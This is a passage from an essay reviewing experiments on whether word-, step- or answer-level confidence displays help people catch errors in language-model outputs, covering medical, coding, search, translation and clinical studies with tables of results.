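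The choice of questions determines how much each fact counts, as the decomposer did before. If an evaluator asks one question about every fact in the tax briefing, the deadline again counts for one part in 25. If the questions come from people deciding whether to appeal, most of them will concern the deadline. The result also depends on the reader. Someone who already knows that Curie died in Passy will forecast well even after reading a bad biography. Readers who ignore the stated 70 per cent will forecast badly, even if the biography is good.

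## What people do with confidence shown at different levels

Finer scores seem likely to improve checking, because they show readers where to look. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested this in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* with 192 people, none of whom worked in medicine. Everyone answered the same eight yes-or-no medical questions using the same texts from GPT-4o mini, which was wrong on four of the questions. Before deciding, people could follow links in the text or search the web.

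The researchers randomly assigned 48 people to each of four displays:

- **None:** the text alone.
- **Whole answer:** a bar with one uncertainty percentage, which the model had stated itself.
- **Each step:** a diagram that linked the main claim to arguments for and against it, each with a percentage based on what the model had stated.
- **Each word:** red shading from the token probabilities, darker for less probable words, with a slider to hide the milder shades.

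| Display | Agreed with the model | When it was right | When it was wrong | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Each step | 66.9% | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 73.0% | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

Only the word-level display significantly changed how often people agreed with the answers. It raised agreement by an estimated 6 points or so for both right and wrong answers, so the shading didn't help people tell them apart. Accuracy did not differ reliably between any of the groups.

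That result depends on the model being wrong half the time. If people kept the same rates of agreement with a model that was right nine times in ten, word-level shading would raise their accuracy from about 79 to 84 per cent, because they would accept more answers and most answers would be right. They would reach 90 per cent if they accepted every answer.

### Fewer checks, but which ones?

The step-level display did not change agreement, but it reduced checking. Compared with no display, link-clicking fell from 55.7 to 31.8 per cent and web searches from 34.2 to 24.7 per cent. Twelve people in this group said they had not verified answers, compared with five who saw the whole-answer bar and four who saw word shading.

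Less checking can be just as good, since looking up a correct answer changes nothing. Villavicencio and colleagues also report the rates separately for right and wrong answers.

| | No display, model right | No display, model wrong | Steps, model right | Steps, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link clicks | 39.3% | 85.1% | 20.2% | 36.6% |
| Web searches | 26.5% | 33.2% | 14.8% | 31.6% |

Most of the drop in searches was on questions the model had answered correctly. Link clicks fell by about half on right answers and by more than half on wrong ones. The drop on wrong answers is more worrying, but people with the step-level display agreed with wrong answers no more often than people with no display, so the lost clicks did little measurable harm. Perhaps the links didn't help much with such hard questions. One participant who felt very confident and reported checking carefully got half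 the answers right, the rate expected from guessing.

The link figures are better evidence of a direction than of an exact rate. They vary between parts of the paper, and one published interval extends to 103 per cent, which is impossible for a share of questions.

It is also unclear why people checked less. The researchers suggest that the diagram raised confidence in the model, but this is based on an exploratory analysis in which the step-level group trusted the model most. In the planned analysis, that group's average confidence in the model was the lowest of the four, and the differences were not significant. There is stronger evidence that the step-level and whole-answer displays made people less confident in their own answers.

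### What else differed between the displays

The experiment shows that a more detailed display doesn't necessarily make people more cautious. But the displays differed in more than their unit, so the experiment doesn't establish that showing confidence word by word makes people agree. The word scores were token probabilities, while the other two sets of scores came from asking the model. One display was a bar, one a diagram and one a heat map. The diagram also set out arguments for and against the answer, which alone could make readers feel that someone had already checked it.

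Villavicencio and colleagues defend this by arguing that each level has its own usual methods and graphics, and that using one approach for all three would put some at a disadvantage. That is a fair way to compare products, but testing the effect of the unit itself would require the same kind of score and the same graphic at every level. For example, researchers could average the same token probabilities over words, steps or the whole answer, and shade the text red in every case.

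The scores may have been of little use. The researchers checked that the three displays didn't plainly contradict one another, but they didn't select answers for the quality of their scores. They also balanced the questions for correctness and for the amount of uncertainty. If this made high uncertainty as common on right answers as on wrong ones, no display could have helped anyone find the errors.

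The rise in agreement is also only modest evidence, because it was one of about ten outcomes measured on each question and the 95 per cent intervals for the two groups overlap (68 to 78 per cent with word shading, 63 to 72 per cent without).

### Keeping the unit and changing the score

An earlier study of programmers instead kept the unit and the graphic fixed and changed the score. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave 30 programmers three short tasks, each with a flawed solution from Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. Each programmer did one task with no highlights, one with improbable tokens highlighted, and one with highlights on tokens that people were likely to edit. The researchers identified these tokens by having six other programmers correct each solution and marking whatever at least four of them changed. Both methods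 highlighted about 200 characters in total.

| | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Tokens likely to be edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per task (limit 10) | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Unit tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | – | 74% | 35% |

Highlighting improbable tokens gave programmers no benefit over no highlighting. They were significantly faster with edit-based highlights than with probability-based ones, though the differences in tests passed could be due to chance. The improbable tokens included variable names and the openings of functions, where a model has many acceptable choices. Programmers changed those tokens about as often without highlighting, so they seem to have ignored most of the highlights.

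This supports the reply that better scores could make fine-grained displays useful, but these scores were unusually good because they came from people who had already fixed the same code. No such record exists for a new answer. There was also a hint that good highlights can narrow attention. In one task, deleting a highlighted "0" made the code pass every test but left a rare case broken. Three of the nine programmers with edit-based highlights submitted code with that flaw, about the same share as in the other groups, but they submitted it sooner.

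In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), 120 people used a GPT-3 search tool to compare the dimensions of cars. For some of them, the tool coloured a number red if its token probability was 50 per cent or less. On the last comparison, where the tool's first reply was often wrong, 26 per cent of people chose correctly without colours, 53 per cent with red alone, and 58 per cent when the tool also coloured confident numbers green. Most of the gain came from people who saw red and asked the tool again.

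That task was especially well suited to span-level warnings. The researchers had given the tool correct measurements for every reply but that one, so low confidence mostly coincided with error. Each warning also marked a single number that users could check with one more query. In a medical explanation, by contrast, readers can rarely work out from a shaded word what to search for.

### The same marks can reassure or alarm

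Word-level marks raised agreement in the medical experiment but lowered it in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024). In that study, 400 people answered logic questions from a law school admission test, then saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answers. One group saw the advice with improbable words in pink or red, and another saw plain advice followed by a reminder to verify it. The table covers cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer.

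| | Followed good advice | Resisted bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 44% |
| Improbable words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 56% |

Highlighting helped people resist bad advice but may also have discouraged them from following good advice, although the drop from 66 to 52 per cent was not statistically significant. Only the reminder, which doesn't show which words or answers are doubtful, did significantly better than plain advice on a combined measure of following good advice and resisting bad. In a second task, guessing the number of beans in a jar, nothing improved the combined measure.

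People in this experiment committed to an answer before they saw any advice, which probably made them more likely to find fault with the advice. The effect of word-level display changes direction from one set-up to another, so it can't be a fixed property of the display.

Marks that have nothing to do with confidence can also reassure readers, because a solution that visibly refers back to the question looks careful whether or not its reasoning is sound. In *HoT* (2025), which introduces a way of prompting models to highlight the facts they use, 63 students judged whether solutions to arithmetic and reading problems were right. With key facts highlighted, they took 47 seconds per solution instead of 62. They recognised 84 per cent of correct solutions, compared with 79 per cent without highlights, but caught only 55 per cent of wrong ones, compared with 72 per cent.

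In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), people gave higher trust ratings to all six ways of showing factuality scores, including colour-coded phrases, than to plain text. Trust ratings won't reveal whether a display reassures people about wrong answers, because that reassurance would also raise the ratings.

### Expert reviewers

Professionals might use fine-grained marks better than lay people because they can quickly judge a doubtful word. The best test is *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), a study of 42 professional translators, 24 of whom corrected machine translations of medical abstracts and social media posts from English into Italian or Dutch. Some saw no highlights. The others saw words highlighted in one of three ways: based on the translation model's own uncertainty, by a model trained on human error labels,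 or because at least two of three other translators had changed them.

No kind of highlight made translators consistently faster. Highlights helped most clearly with 13 serious errors that the researchers had planted, such as reversed numbers and missing negations. Translators with highlights corrected 16 to 20 per cent more of these errors. But most said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, and some called the highlights a distraction.

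Translators found even the human-made marks of little use, which suggests that better scores alone would not be enough. But these marks were not a perfect guide to errors. Italian translators changed only 37 per cent of the characters marked this way, and Dutch translators 26 per cent, so professionals often disagreed about what needed changing. Each display had three translators per language, so individual habits also affect the results a great deal. Translators into Italian who had highlights edited more than twice as much as colleagues who saw none, while translators into Dutch who had them edited about a third less.

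Evidence from medicine is more limited. *CARE* (2026) describes a tool that flags sentences in a patient's records that a model's summary may have wrongly left out. Three clinicians, all co-authors, tried it on benchmark cases. The study counted an omission as identified if either the clinician highlighted it or the tool flagged it, so the result could improve even if the clinicians ignored every flag.

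Clinicians seem to find smaller units easier to judge. In *VeriFact* (2025), they compared statements with patients' records and agreed with one another on 88.5 per cent of atomic claims from model-written text, against 84.7 per cent of sentences. However, they were given each statement to check, whereas a reviewer with a long document has to choose what to check. None of these experiments compares how well claim-level and sentence-level confidence help with that choice.

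### One percentage, several meanings

A single score for the whole answer avoids visual clutter, but readers disagree about what it measures. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users about percentages attached to answers. Some read the number as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was right or the share that came from the cited source. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

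For the Curie answer, the first reading gives 59 per cent if errors are independent, and the second gives 91 per cent. A system could calculate either number correctly and still mislead half its readers. One interviewee also took high confidence to mean that the system had double-checked its work.

In a follow-up experiment with 5,151 people, Warren and colleagues attached confidence labels, percentages or source information to a chatbot's answers on gardening, mathematics and medicine. These additions slightly changed how people saw the chatbot, but the effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right.

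The programmers in the code study also disliked a whole-output score, for a more practical reason. One of them pointed out that programmers have to debug any code that isn't certain to be correct, and the percentage doesn't show them where to start.

### Showing readers where to start

In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to highlight whatever seemed doubtful in long answers about people, events and science. They marked single words, sentences, whole passages and relations between statements. One reader noticed that, according to one answer, something was observed in 1054 but "first detected" in 1968. Scoring the two dates separately could miss this contradiction. Readers were also unsure how much text to highlight, much as annotators are when they mark errors.

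Mei and colleagues built a tool that ranks doubtful material for inspection and shows each item's context, the reasons for doubt and suggested actions. Eighteen people each used the tool and, separately, ordinary confidence cues to check answers under a limited budget. They checked more efficiently, directed their effort better and reported a lower workload with the tool.

This is the most direct support for the reply that a better display could change the result. The tool also addresses the programmers' complaint that they often didn't know what to do about a highlighted token. But it changed the unit, the order, the explanations and the suggested actions all at once, so the size of the units may have contributed little to the improvement. An editor might do nearly as well with ordinary sentences if the list put the doubtful ones first and explained what to check.
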